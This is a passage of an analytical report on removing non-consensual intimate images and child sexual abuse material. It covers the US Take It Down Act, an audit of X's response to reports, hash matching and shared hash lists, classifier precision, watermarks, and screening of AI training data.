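Equal effort therefore seems justified for violent images that depict or threaten an identifiable person. Terrorist propaganda may also warrant removal, but for reasons that apply equally to real footage. For most other violent images, labels, warnings and age limits would restrict legitimate speech less than removal would, provided that platforms apply them in time. Meta could automatically label only still images as AI-generated and relied on users to disclose synthetic video. Its policy staff did not examine the Haifa video until the Board had taken up the case, and they concluded that it was too late for a label to matter.

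## Testing whether reported images are removed

A moderator usually can't tell from a nude picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication. Platforms that allow consensual nudity therefore depend on the people depicted to report images published without their consent, an arrangement known as notice and removal. Measuring how well it works requires knowing how many valid reports a platform received, how many of the reported images it removed and how long each removal took. Platforms publish very little of this information, so researchers have posted and reported test images, inspected reporting forms and interviewed victims.

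### From finding an image to getting it removed

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes what a victim typically has to do. She first has to learn that the image exists, perhaps from a friend, a stranger or a search for her own name. She then has to find a way to report it. Large platforms have forms, but on a smaller site she may have to email whoever runs it, and some sites offer no contact at all. She also has to choose whether to report it as an intimate image posted without her consent or, if she owns the copyright, as copyright infringement.

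Copyright is a powerful ground for requesting removal in the US because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) shields platforms from liability for their users' infringements if they remove the material promptly after a notice. But the copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so a victim can file a notice for a selfie but usually not for a picture that a former partner took. On X, the victim must also give her full name and street address, which the company passes on to the person who posted the image.

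The platform's staff or software then review the report, and they may remove the image, reject the report or do nothing. Removal may cover only one copy. When Li and colleagues reported one of two identical images on X in a preliminary test, the other stayed up, even if the same account had posted both. A victim may therefore have to report every copy she finds.

Victims don't find every image or report every one they find, so a platform can have a high removal rate for reported images while most images stay online. Suppose users post 1,000 images, victims find 400 of them and report 200, and the platform removes 190. It has removed 95% of the images reported to it but only 19% of those posted.

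### What the Take It Down Act requires

The Act's removal rules apply to "covered platforms". Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes these as websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-generated content. According to Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, sites devoted to NCII are covered too, but internet providers, email services and sites that mostly publish material they have selected themselves are exempt. The Act shares its name with Take It Down, an unconnected service that NCMEC runs for people whose nude images date from before they turned 18.

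Under the text published by GovInfo, a valid request must be in writing and contain four things:

- the signature of the person depicted, or of someone authorised to act for them
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information
- contact details

The list does not include proof of identity or copyright ownership. Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies. Orrick and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, both describe removing duplicates as an outright duty, but the Act's wording is weaker. The requirement also doesn't cover an edited version or a new fake of the same woman, so she would have to report each one separately.

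Many sexualised edits, such as bikini pictures, fall outside the US definition of an intimate image, so the duty to remove reported images within 48 hours may not apply to them. Techdirt expects people to report them under the Take It Down Act anyway, and platforms can still remove them under their own rules.

A platform that fails to "reasonably comply" faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC (2026). Publishing the images is a separate crime, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

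Harlan, Jo and Crockett note in *Mapping the Burden* that an amendment to Britain's Crime and Policing Bill sets the same 48-hour limit. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to accept reports of illegal content and decide on them in a timely and diligent way, but it sets no fixed deadline. Platforms must also give users reasons for removing their posts, and larger services must let those users challenge the decision.

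### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal rules on 19 May and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or provide no way to make them. The week before, its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline.

Later in May, the FTC (2026) warned 12 companies offering nudify tools that they appeared to be breaking the law by having no removal process, though it stated in its letter that this was not a formal finding. Even if these companies fully complied, they might remove few images, because nudify services usually deliver pictures privately to customers.

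TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) covers seizures made in June. NCOSE, which campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, calls them the first domain seizures under the law in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026). Seizing a domain can cut off access to a whole collection at once without any victim having to file a report, so these seizures don't show that platforms respond to reports.

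In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), with instructions for people who have waited 48 hours without a removal or a reply. By early December the agency appeared to have announced no lawsuit or fine against any platform under the removal rules. That could mean that platforms are complying, that investigations are still under way or that the agency has chosen not to act. Advocates quoted in Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) expected that strong implementation would require court cases.

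### Fifty test images on X

The most direct test of a platform's response to reports took place on X in 2024, before the Act passed. Li and colleagues examined whether the grounds for a report affected removal. They used a generative model to make nude pictures of five invented white women who appeared to be in their twenties or thirties. Facial recognition software and reverse image searches found no real person who resembled them.

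The researchers then created ten X accounts and posted all five pictures from each, for a total of 50 posts. They gave every post the same three pornographic hashtags and no caption. After 10 to 12 days they reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts as non-consensual nudity. A week later they reported the 25 posts from the other five as copyright violations. Each report covered a single post and came from an account in the name of the woman depicted. The reports all opened with nearly identical text.

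| | Reported as non-consensual nudity | Reported as copyright violations |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within three weeks | 0 | 25 |
| Time to removal | None removed | About 13 to 25 hours, average 20.3 |
| Accounts suspended | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, temporarily |
| Average views per post | 9.1 | 7.4 |

X did not respond to any of the nudity reports, although its policy at the time was to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who originally posted nonconsensual nude images. All 50 pictures had stayed up for at least ten days before anyone reported them. That is less surprising, because X allows consensual nudity and had no way of knowing that these pictures were meant to be nonconsensual.

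Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the law, since a federal statute backed the copyright reports and only X's own policy backed the nudity reports. This is the most plausible explanation, but X also required official identification for a nudity report and not for a copyright claim. X may have treated the nudity reports as incomplete because the women in the images were invented and had no genuine identity documents, which a real victim could have supplied. However, X asked for more information when the researchers sent a copyright claim with too little detail in a preliminary test, and it made no such request after the nudity reports.

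### How much 25 reports can show

None of the 25 reports led to a removal, but X may still have removed some such images. If X removed a share *p* of them, and the outcome of each report was independent, the probability that all 25 images would stay up is (1 − *p*)²⁵. That probability falls to 2.5% when *p* is 13.7%, so the 95% confidence interval for the removal rate is 0% to 13.7%. The same calculation for the copyright reports gives an interval of 86.3% to 100%.

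The reports were probably not independent, though. X removed all the copyright-reported pictures of any one woman within minutes, which suggests that it handled them in batches. If X also batched the nudity reports by woman, the researchers observed five decisions rather than 25. And if nobody at X was working through nudity reports during those three weeks, the researchers observed only that the queue was unattended.

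| What counts as one independent observation | Removals | Highest removal rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Each report | 0 of 25 | 13.7% |
| Each woman depicted | 0 of 5 | 52% |
| The whole queue | 0 of 1 | 97.5% |

The evidence that the two routes differ is stronger than the evidence for either removal rate. Suppose there were ten batches, one for each woman under each route, and X removed five of the batches for reasons unrelated to the route. The chance that those five would be exactly the copyright batches is 1 in 252.

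The narrowness of the test is a bigger problem than chance. The researchers studied one company for a few weeks, using new accounts whose posts drew about eight views each. Moderators might respond faster to a picture that thousands of people are seeing, or to a complaint from a celebrity's lawyer. They might respond more slowly when the poster is an established user. All five women were white, so the audit didn't test whether X treats victims of different races differently. It does show that a large platform could leave every reported image up for three weeks while its published policy banned them, and that the same company could remove the same pictures within about a day.

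### Why nobody has simply run the test again

X now has a separate form for reports under the Act, and people in the US can use it without an account. X's *US Take It Down Act* says the company will remove the images within 48 hours and notify the person who reported them. CTV News' *US enforces law to crack down on sexual deepfakes* quotes X as saying it has "zero tolerance" for such images. X had a strict written policy in 2024 too, so these promises are weak evidence of what it does.

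No repeat of the audit appears to have been published since the Act's deadline. In the University of Michigan article *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), the audit's lead author, Qiwei Li, says the law might better address the failure her team documented, but she reports no new test.

Running the same test under the Act would be difficult. The removal duty protects an "identifiable individual", so a platform that ignored a report about an invented woman probably wouldn't break the law. Using a volunteer's likeness wouldn't solve this, because the volunteer would have agreed to the posting and would then have to state that she hadn't. A more realistic test would follow real cases. With victims' permission, a helpline could record when each report was submitted and check 48 hours later whether the image was still up.

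Such a study would need more cases than the 2024 audit did, because its purpose would be to confirm that a system works. Even if a platform removed every sampled image on time, the researchers would need 72 independent cases for the lower end of the 95% range to reach 95%. With 25 successes out of 25, the true rate of on-time removal could still be as low as 86%.

### Reporting forms and the people who use them

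Checking whether a platform has a reporting form is much easier. Indicator examined 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026, looking for a way to report synthetic NCII. By the deadline it had found one at every service except Apple, where it looked at the App Store. At five of the 16, including Apple, it found no link for people who weren't logged in, although two of those companies said one would open on 19 May. This matters because a victim may have no account on the site where someone posts her picture.

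The forms that Indicator found were not always easy to recognise. Bluesky put deepfakes under "Adult content", and Snap's app had no option that mentioned deepfakes. Indicator also cites a review by Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, who found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the official forms down in search results. Although 15 of the 16 services provided forms, a form does not guarantee removal. X had one in 2024 too, and it removed none of the images reported through it.

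Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search, recording each screen and choice that a victim would face. They found the systems onerous, unclear and liable to traumatise people again. Most of the platforms kept a reported image visible while they considered the complaint. The researchers also describe cases in which a platform hid the image only from the person who reported it, so a victim might wrongly believe it had been removed. Anyone testing removal therefore needs to check from a different account.

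Harlan and colleagues draw on a 2026 interview study by Li and other researchers, which describes platforms as "crime scene, evidence locker, judge, jury". The platform hosts the abusive images, controls the evidence and decides whether the images stay up. The Act leaves survivors to do all the work that Li describes in Hindi's article: searching for their own abusive images, documenting them, reporting them, continuing to check and starting again when the images reappear on another site.

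Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which 95% of interviewees were dissatisfied with how platforms had responded. But only 29% of the survivors in that study had experienced intimate image abuse on social media, so most of the dissatisfaction concerned other kinds of abuse. People whose images were removed quickly may also be less likely to seek help from a charity or volunteer for an interview. On the other hand, interviews about reporting miss everyone who gave up before filing a report. The 95% is good evidence of a widespread problem among abuse survivors who deal with platforms, but it can't be converted into a removal rate for NCII.

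### Why the hours matter

The value of a removal depends on how many people would have seen the image afterwards. Suppose the number of views per hour halves every *h* hours after posting. If the platform removes the image after *t* hours, the share of views prevented is 2^(−*t*/*h*).

| Time from posting to removal | Views halve every 6 hours | Views halve every 24 hours | Views halve every 10 days |
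|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 20 hours | 10% | 56% | 94% |
| 48 hours | 0.4% | 25% | 87% |
| 7 days | Almost none | 0.8% | 62% |
| 21 days | Almost none | Almost none | 23% |

Removal 48 hours after posting prevents less than 1% of the views in the fastest case and 87% in the slowest. The Act's 48-hour deadline, however, runs from when the platform receives the request, whereas the table counts from posting. If a victim finds and reports an image five days after it was posted and the platform takes the full 48 hours, the seven-day row applies.

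Research suggests that the fast cases are common on social media. Li and colleagues cite studies showing that online content peaks within 30 hours and that popular hashtags lose attention after 17 hours. A post can keep drawing views long after its peak, so these figures don't give a halving time. The figures also describe ordinary posts, and NCII may spread differently. But they make it likely that much of the exposure on a social network comes before a victim could have found the image, reported it and waited two days.

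Images on dedicated sites or in search results probably attract views more slowly. Techdirt describes victims' fear that anyone who looks them up, such as an employer or a new partner, will find the pictures. Removing the images after three weeks could still spare these victims years of exposure. It would also prevent some harm that view counts don't measure, since one view by an employer may matter more than a thousand by strangers.

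The Center for Countering Digital Hate rechecked the 101 sexualised images of children in its Grok sample in mid-January 2026 and found that about 29% were still accessible. Grok had made all of them by 8 January, so even the newest were about a week old. Allowing for chance, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 38%. Nobody knows how many of the 101 images had been reported, or whether X or the users themselves had removed the missing ones. The check therefore shows that X failed to clear all such images within a week, but not whether it ignored reports about them.

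### Wrongful removal

The main objection to the Act is that people will use it to remove lawful material. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that NCII is a serious and gendered harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship" because of the incentives it creates. A platform risks a fine if it leaves up an image after a valid request, but is immune from claims if it removes a lawful image in good faith. Techdirt adds that the Act sets no penalty for bad-faith requests and gives the person who posted the image no right to appeal.

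The size of this incentive depends on how often the FTC penalises failures to remove images. Suppose a moderator thinks a request has only a 10% chance of being genuine. If the FTC penalised every failure at the maximum rate, leaving the image up would cost the platform $5,309 on average (10% of $53,088), far more than almost any single post is worth to it. If the FTC penalised one failure in a thousand, the average cost would be about $5, and the platform might take the time to check. Platforms can't know in advance how strict the FTC will be, so removing the image is the safer choice.

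Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator she was particularly worried about false reports against trans people, sex workers who publish images of themselves, and political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law for himself too, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". Pfefferkorn also expects the FTC to be more lenient with companies close to the administration. If she is right, other companies would face the most pressure to remove too much.

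Supporters of the Act emphasise the harm of leaving real images up. Their best evidence is the audit of X, in which 25 reports with no law behind them led to no removals. The Act also contains some protection against misuse, since the person making a request must sign it, state their good-faith belief and provide contact details. Platforms have immunity only for removals made in good faith, based on facts that make the unlawful publication apparent.

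Those safeguards don't satisfy everyone on the victims' side. Harlan and colleagues report that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the US helpline for NCII, considers the Act "highly susceptible to abuse" because it has no safeguards against false complaints. Li told Hindi that legal pressure works but that a law requiring fast removal "risks creating collateral damage". Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act is US Law* raises the opposite concern, that the Act's ambiguous requirements let companies do only the minimum needed to avoid enforcement. Both problems could occur at once if a platform automatically granted simple requests and neglected harder ones.

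There is still almost no direct evidence on how many requests under the Take It Down Act are false. The 2024 audit provides indirect evidence, because X granted all 25 of its copyright claims even though the women supposedly making them didn't exist and their addresses were randomly generated. Under copyright law, a user can contest a removal, and a person who knowingly sends a false notice can be liable for damages. Critics want these safeguards in the Act too, but X granted the false copyright claims even with the safeguards in place. If a platform grants every properly completed request, its rate of wrongful removal will equal the share of requests that are false.

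The case for adding an appeal to the Act is strong even without that number. A platform could still remove the image within 48 hours, then consider the poster's objection while the image stayed offline. A sex worker could get her own pictures restored, and a victim would not have to wait any longer for the first removal. The victim might have to answer a dishonest appeal from the man who posted the image, so the platform would need to handle the appeal without giving him her name or address, which X shares with the poster in copyright claims.

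## Finding copies and new images automatically

A victim who relies on notice and removal may have to find and report every copy of an image herself. Platforms can automate part of this work by checking new uploads for copies of images already identified as abusive. A newly generated image has no earlier version to compare it with, so a classifier must judge it by its appearance, which is much more error-prone.

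### How software recognises a copy

Exact matching uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from every bit of a file. Identical files get the same code, and different files almost never share one. But changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so exact matching misses copies that someone has resized or saved at a lower quality.

Perceptual hashing tolerates such changes, because near-identical images get near-identical codes. PDQ, a public algorithm from Facebook, works like this:

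1. The software reduces the picture to a blurred 64-by-64 grid in shades of grey, discarding colour and fine detail.
2. It describes the grid as a combination of wave patterns, from broad to fine, using a calculation called a discrete cosine transform. It keeps the values for 256 of the broadest patterns.
3. It writes a 1 for each value above the median of the 256 and a 0 for each of the others, which gives a code of 256 bits.
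4. It compares this code with one on a list of known images and counts the positions where they differ. This count is the Hamming distance.
5. It declares a match if the distance is no greater than a chosen threshold. PDQ's documentation recommends 31.

The invented codes below have 16 bits instead of 256.

| Picture | Code | Distance from the listed image |
|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 1011 0010 1101 0100 | 0 |
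| Copy saved at lower quality | 1011 0110 1101 0000 | 2 |
| Different picture with a similar layout | 1001 0110 1001 0101 | 4 |
| Heavily edited copy | 0111 1010 1100 0010 | 6 |
| Unrelated picture | 0110 1011 0001 0110 | 8 |

No threshold classifies all four images correctly. At a threshold of 2, the software finds the lower-quality copy but misses the edited one. At 6, it finds both copies but also wrongly matches the different picture with a similar layout.

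Longer codes separate pictures much better. Two random 256-bit codes would differ in about 128 places and almost never in 31 or fewer. But real pictures are less varied than random codes. Portraits share a basic layout, and researchers testing other widely used perceptual hashes found that different faces matched far more often than chance would predict. Pictures with few features, such as a nearly blank wall, also give unreliable codes, so PDQ computes a quality score, and its documentation recommends discarding codes that score below 50.

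Even very rare errors add up on a large platform, because the software compares each upload with the whole list. With 100 million uploads a day and a list of 3.2 million codes, it makes 320 trillion comparisons a day. If one in a trillion produced a false match, the platform would have about 320 false matches a day.

A perceptual hash also captures a picture's layout and not its meaning. If a nudify service changes only the clothing in a woman's photograph, the fake may get a code close to the original's. A platform that blocked every near match to the fake could then block the original too. This is a good reason for a person to check near matches before the platform punishes anyone.

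### The shared lists

A platform can use hash lists that other organisations maintain, so it doesn't need to hold the abusive images itself. The main list for adults is StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL runs through its Revenge Porn Helpline. The user selects an image on her own device, the software computes a hash there, and only the hash is sent. According to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025), the number of images on the list had grown 97% in a year, and the service had handled over 785,000 cases.

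NCMEC's Take It Down service works in a similar way for people who were under 18 when the image was taken. In 2025, it received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos. NCMEC has a separate list of CSAM that its analysts have reviewed. The IWF's list contains about 3.05 million images and 175,000 videos, according to its *All-time hash data*.

| List | Who decides what goes on it | Published size | Who uses it |
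|---|---|---|---|
| StopNCII | The adult in the image | 2 million images, late 2025 | 17 services, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, X, Bing and OnlyFans |
| Take It Down | The person in the image, if under 18 at the time | Over 273,000 files submitted in 2025 | Platforms that volunteer |
| NCMEC's CSAM list | NCMEC analysts, after at least three reviews | Over 12.1 million hashes, end of 2025 | 78 companies |
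| IWF list | IWF assessors | 3,224,085 hashes, end of 2025 | 54 members subscribed in 2025 |

These sizes can't be added to get the total number of abusive images, because the same image may be on several lists. The lists also differ in how much their images have been checked. Nobody at StopNCII sees the images, so a platform has to confirm that a matching upload is NCII. Otherwise, someone could submit a lawful picture they disliked and have it blocked everywhere.

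The services wrote their rules mainly for real photographs, and the rules fit synthetic images less well. StopNCII accepts AI-generated images, but the user must still have the image, according to the service's website, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, so someone who has only heard about a fake can't submit it.

Teenagers may find it harder to submit a fake image of themselves. NCMEC recommends Take It Down for AI-generated images as well as real ones, but tells users not to download a sexual image in order to submit it, and to use the device on which it was originally taken. A girl who has seen a fake of herself on a classmate's phone has no such device. NCMEC directs people in this position to its CyberTipline or its telephone line instead.

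Coverage depends on which companies take part. When Take It Down launched in 2023, NCMEC named Facebook, Instagram, OnlyFans, Pornhub and Yubo as participating platforms. Listing an image has no effect on sites outside the scheme, and NCMEC warns that participating platforms may have limited ability to remove copies posted earlier. X is a StopNCII partner, but that alone does not show which parts of its platform X scans or what threshold it uses.

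Companies also use different hashing systems, and codes from one system don't work in another. This has been a particular problem for video. *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*, from the industry group Tech Coalition, describes a project in which NCMEC and the non-profit Thorn initially recomputed codes for more than 220,000 known CSAM videos in formats that Google and Meta could use. The project has now processed over 784,000 videos, 435,000 of them in 2025. Before the project, a known video could pass a company's checks because the company had no code for it in the right format.

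### How often the lists produce a match

The number of images on a list does not show how many uploads the list has stopped. If someone threatens to share a picture but never does, listing it produces no match even if the system works perfectly. SWGfL gave no count of matches or removals when it announced the two million images. NCMEC's figures for Take It Down also cover only submissions. The service is anonymous, so it can't tell users whether a platform has found their pictures.

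Image Intercept is the IWF's free checking service for smaller companies. The IWF's *How We Work With Companies* reports that it checked more than 12.5 million images and videos between the start of testing in July 2025 and the end of the year, with over 16,000 confirmed matches, or about one per 780 files. This is good evidence that people still try to upload known CSAM to ordinary services, and that matching can catch these attempts.

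The one in 780 figure doesn't measure the prevalence of CSAM on those services, because it excludes material that isn't on the IWF's list, and a few people repeatedly uploading the same files could account for many of the matches. It also doesn't measure recall, since the IWF did not report how many altered copies got through.

Two other removal figures do not measure hash matching. StopNCII's website gives a removal rate of over 90%, with more than 300,000 images removed, but both figures are for the Revenge Porn Helpline. NCMEC sent platforms more than 172,000 notices about images of children in 2025, and the average time to removal was 2.6 days. Staff send these notices repeatedly until the platform deals with the material.

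Researchers could measure recall without handling abusive material. They could add the codes of harmless test pictures to a list, with the platforms' agreement, then upload exact, compressed and edited copies and record which copies the software matched. This would test the matching system a platform runs, including its threshold, instead of the algorithm alone.

### What regulators now require

In the US, companies choose whether to use NCMEC's lists, although the Take It Down Act requires reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies of a reported image. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, went further in its *Statement* (2026), published on 18 May, which recommended that certain services use hash matching for intimate images, with a database at least as good as StopNCII's. Ofcom expects the measure to "materially reduce" the prevalence of intimate image abuse on those services,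 but it has been in force only since 30 September 2026.

A service can use another method instead of hash matching if it proves that the method is equally effective, according to Ofcom (2026). This option gives companies a reason to measure their own recall, because they can't show that two methods are equally effective without testing both. A service that fails in its legal duties can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

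Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by late October, Ofcom had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, which it did not name. Several services were adding StopNCII's system. Several others had blocked UK visitors, which reduces what British users see but leaves the images available elsewhere.

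Ofcom finalised more rules on 16 November. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a British government announcement, says pornography sites will have to use hash matching for CSAM and other platforms for terrorist material. The rules on terrorist material could help with extremist images, but a match shows only that a file is a copy of something on a list, not whether the person who posted it is a supporter sharing propaganda or a journalist reporting on it.

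Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that large platforms will also have to look for CSAM that nobody has seen before. This duty covers only content that users share publicly. If Parliament approves the rules, they will take effect in February 2027.

Private messages remain a large gap. With end-to-end encryption, the company carrying a message can't see the picture in it, so it can't compute a hash on its own servers. The alternative is to scan pictures on the user's device before they are encrypted. Supporters say no other method can find CSAM in encrypted messages, while security researchers and privacy campaigners argue that scanning on the device defeats the purpose of encryption. Ofcom says it has no power to regulate devices under the Online Safety Act. It can order a company to use accredited detection software, including in private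 messages, but by mid-November it had not announced any accredited tools.

### Why a new image matches nothing

Hash matching works only for images that someone has already found. A nudify service can produce 50 pictures of the same woman in different poses, and listing the hash of one does little to stop the other 49. When offenders train an AI model to reproduce a child victim's likeness, each new scene it generates also has a new hash, even if hashes of earlier images of the child have been listed for years.

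Matching is still useful for synthetic images once people share copies. IWF assessors create a hash for each image or video they judge to be child sexual abuse, so the AI files they identify can go on their hash list too. They added 317,101 items to the list in 2025. If those included all 8,029 realistic AI files they found that year, AI material made up about 2.5% of the additions.

Matching helps more when more uploads are repeats. Just over half of the images that companies sent to the CyberTipline in 2025 were repeats. This probably overstates the share of repeats among all abusive images online, because companies find known images more easily than new ones. The share may be even lower for synthetic images, because making a new one takes little effort.

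### How classifiers try to fill the gap

A classifier is a model trained on images that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. It gives each new image a score, and the platform blocks images that score above a chosen threshold or sends them to a reviewer. Because the classifier learns general features, it can flag an image that nobody has seen before. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful images but also flags more harmless ones.

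Classifiers are better suited to CSAM than to NCII. A sexual image of a young child is abusive whoever posted it, so the picture contains most of the evidence. The hardest cases are older teenagers, whom even trained assessors struggle to tell from adults. With adults, the picture rarely shows whether the person consented. A classifier may detect nudity, and other software may detect signs of AI, but both could also flag synthetic nudes that a performer publishes of herself.

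As AI images become more realistic, software that tries to tell them from photographs has a harder task because there are fewer visible flaws to detect. A CSAM classifier trained on photographs might do better on realistic fakes than on crude ones, because they look more like its training examples. A test on AI images from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to either tool's performance in 2026.

Public measurements on AI CSAM are scarce, partly because few organisations are legally allowed to hold the images needed for a test. Martin reports that Ofcom has "a high degree of confidence" in detection tools for CSAM images, but this is the regulator's overall judgement and does not include an error rate for new AI-made images.

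The Delft team's 2026 study of Grok is one of the few to measure automatic detection of AI-made pictures of adults and children together. The team's model wrongly flagged 1,117 of the roughly 48,500 conversations that were not confirmed cases, a false-positive rate of about 2.3%. The share of real cases it caught is uncertain because the researchers checked so few unflagged conversations.

A platform scanning uploads might get different results. The Delft model had access to the user's request, whereas a platform often has only the picture. On the other hand, Grok's conversations probably included many more borderline sexual pictures than ordinary uploads do, which would have raised the number of false alarms.

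A general-purpose AI model's own safety filters may also stop it from classifying the worst images. If filters blocked the same share of uploads as in the TikTok audit, 11,000 in a million would go unassessed. If only 100 of the million were harmful, all 100 could be among those 11,000.

### One million uploads, 100 of them harmful

Suppose a platform receives one million uploads, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

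- Harmful images flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmless images flagged: 999,900 × 0.001 = about 1,000
- Precision: 95 ÷ 1,095 = 8.7%

If the platform deleted everything the classifier flagged, it would make more than ten wrongful deletions for each correct one. The next table varies one or two assumptions at a time.

| Harmful per million | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
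|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 100 | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |

The second row requires a better classifier. The third is closer to what happens when a platform keeps the same classifier but flags only images with higher scores. False alarms fall by 90%, but missed harmful images rise from 5 to 30. The original classifier looks excellent in the last row only because harmful images are 100 times as common there.

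With its false-positive rate of 2.3%, the Delft model would produce about 23,000 false alarms per million uploads, and its precision would be below 0.5% even with perfect recall.

Low precision is much more tolerable when people check flagged images before the platform removes them. At 30 seconds an image, one person could check the original 1,095 flagged images in about nine hours. If reviewers correctly confirmed 95% of the harmful images and wrongly confirmed 2% of the harmless ones, the platform would remove about 90 harmful images and 20 harmless ones. Precision would rise from 8.7% to 82%, while the share of harmful images removed would fall from 95% to 90%.

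For a platform with 100 million uploads a day, however, the same classifier would produce about 109,500 flags, enough work for 114 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Many of them would spend that time looking for child abuse among mostly harmless pictures. A platform could save money by sending the flags to the police unreviewed, but the police would then bear the cost. The Washington Times (2026) describes how false positives overwhelm investigators, who waste resources on bogus leads.

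Readers of company reports should check whether a person has confirmed the material. For 2025, Amazon gives a total of 1,120,171 reports of suspected CSAM and 26,500 reports of confirmed CSAM. An unconfirmed file may still be CSAM, so the difference between these figures is not a count of false positives.

### Labels and watermarks

Some AI developers mark the images their models make. One method, used in the C2PA standard that several large technology companies support, adds a signed record to the file stating which tool made or edited the image. Another method, used in Google's SynthID, hides a pattern in the pixels that people can't see but software can detect. The pattern can't hold as much information as the signed record, but it is more likely to survive when someone copies the picture without its metadata.

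These marks can show police that a picture is synthetic, so they can avoid searching for a child who doesn't exist and give priority to a child who may be in danger. NCMEC calls such labelling critical to how police prioritise reports. Marks could also improve the hotlines' counts, help trace an image to the service that made it, and warn viewers that a war scene is fabricated.

A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is real. Metadata is easy to lose, sometimes by accident, and the user of an open-weight model can often choose not to add a mark. Marks are most dependable on pictures from the large hosted services, but offenders who fear being traced tend to avoid those services.

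Even perfect marks would be a very poor detector of harm. Suppose 300,000 of the million uploads are AI-made, including 60 of the 100 harmful images. Blocking every marked image would stop those 60, but it would also block 299,940 harmless images and miss the other 40 harmful ones, which are real photographs.

An AI mark doesn't prove that nobody was abused. The Internet Watch Foundation has seen offenders use AI to sharpen old, low-resolution abuse images. A mark on such an image would correctly show that someone had used AI, but the image would still record the abuse of a real child. Police who set it aside as synthetic could overlook an unidentified victim.

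## Removing the ability from the model itself

Hash matching and classifiers deal with images that already exist. A developer can instead try to build a model that cannot make harmful images, either by leaving them out of the training data or by changing the model's parameters after training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off a separate safety filter, but has to retrain the model to restore an ability it lacks. The value of these two methods depends on how much of the ability they remove and how easily retraining brings it back.

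### Screening the training data

The training set for an image model can contain billions of captioned pictures from the web, too many for people to check. Developers can screen them with hash lists and classifiers, as platforms do with uploads, and discard whatever these flag. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of fast image generators, found that a cautious classifier threshold for sexual content still kept over 90% of the pictures in one collection. According to the same study, developers usually disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can rarely check what they screened out.

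Stability AI trained early versions of its open-weight model Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to pictures on the web (404 Media). *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) showed that some of these links led to CSAM. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known images, and SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports more than 1,000. Both figures are minimums because the researchers checked only part of the dataset and used hashes, which miss images not already on a list of known material.

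Even 1,000 images would be one in five million of the pictures. Someone who inspected 100,000 pictures at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding one, so spot checks are almost useless for finding them.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it, and people still use those models. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download. The problem extends beyond LAION, since most of the AI-related reports NCMEC received in 2025 concerned potential CSAM in Amazon's training data.

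### Keeping children out of the data

A model trained without CSAM can still generate it by combining concepts it learned separately. Thorn and other child-safety groups therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing pictures of children works.

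The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 93.9% of the pictures of children, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures that showed people but no children. It discarded 27.2% of a dataset of 2.3 million pictures, although only about 7% showed a child, so roughly three quarters of the discarded pictures showed no child. If it filtered a dataset of two billion pictures with the same detection rate, and 7% of them showed children, about 8.5 million pictures of children would remain.

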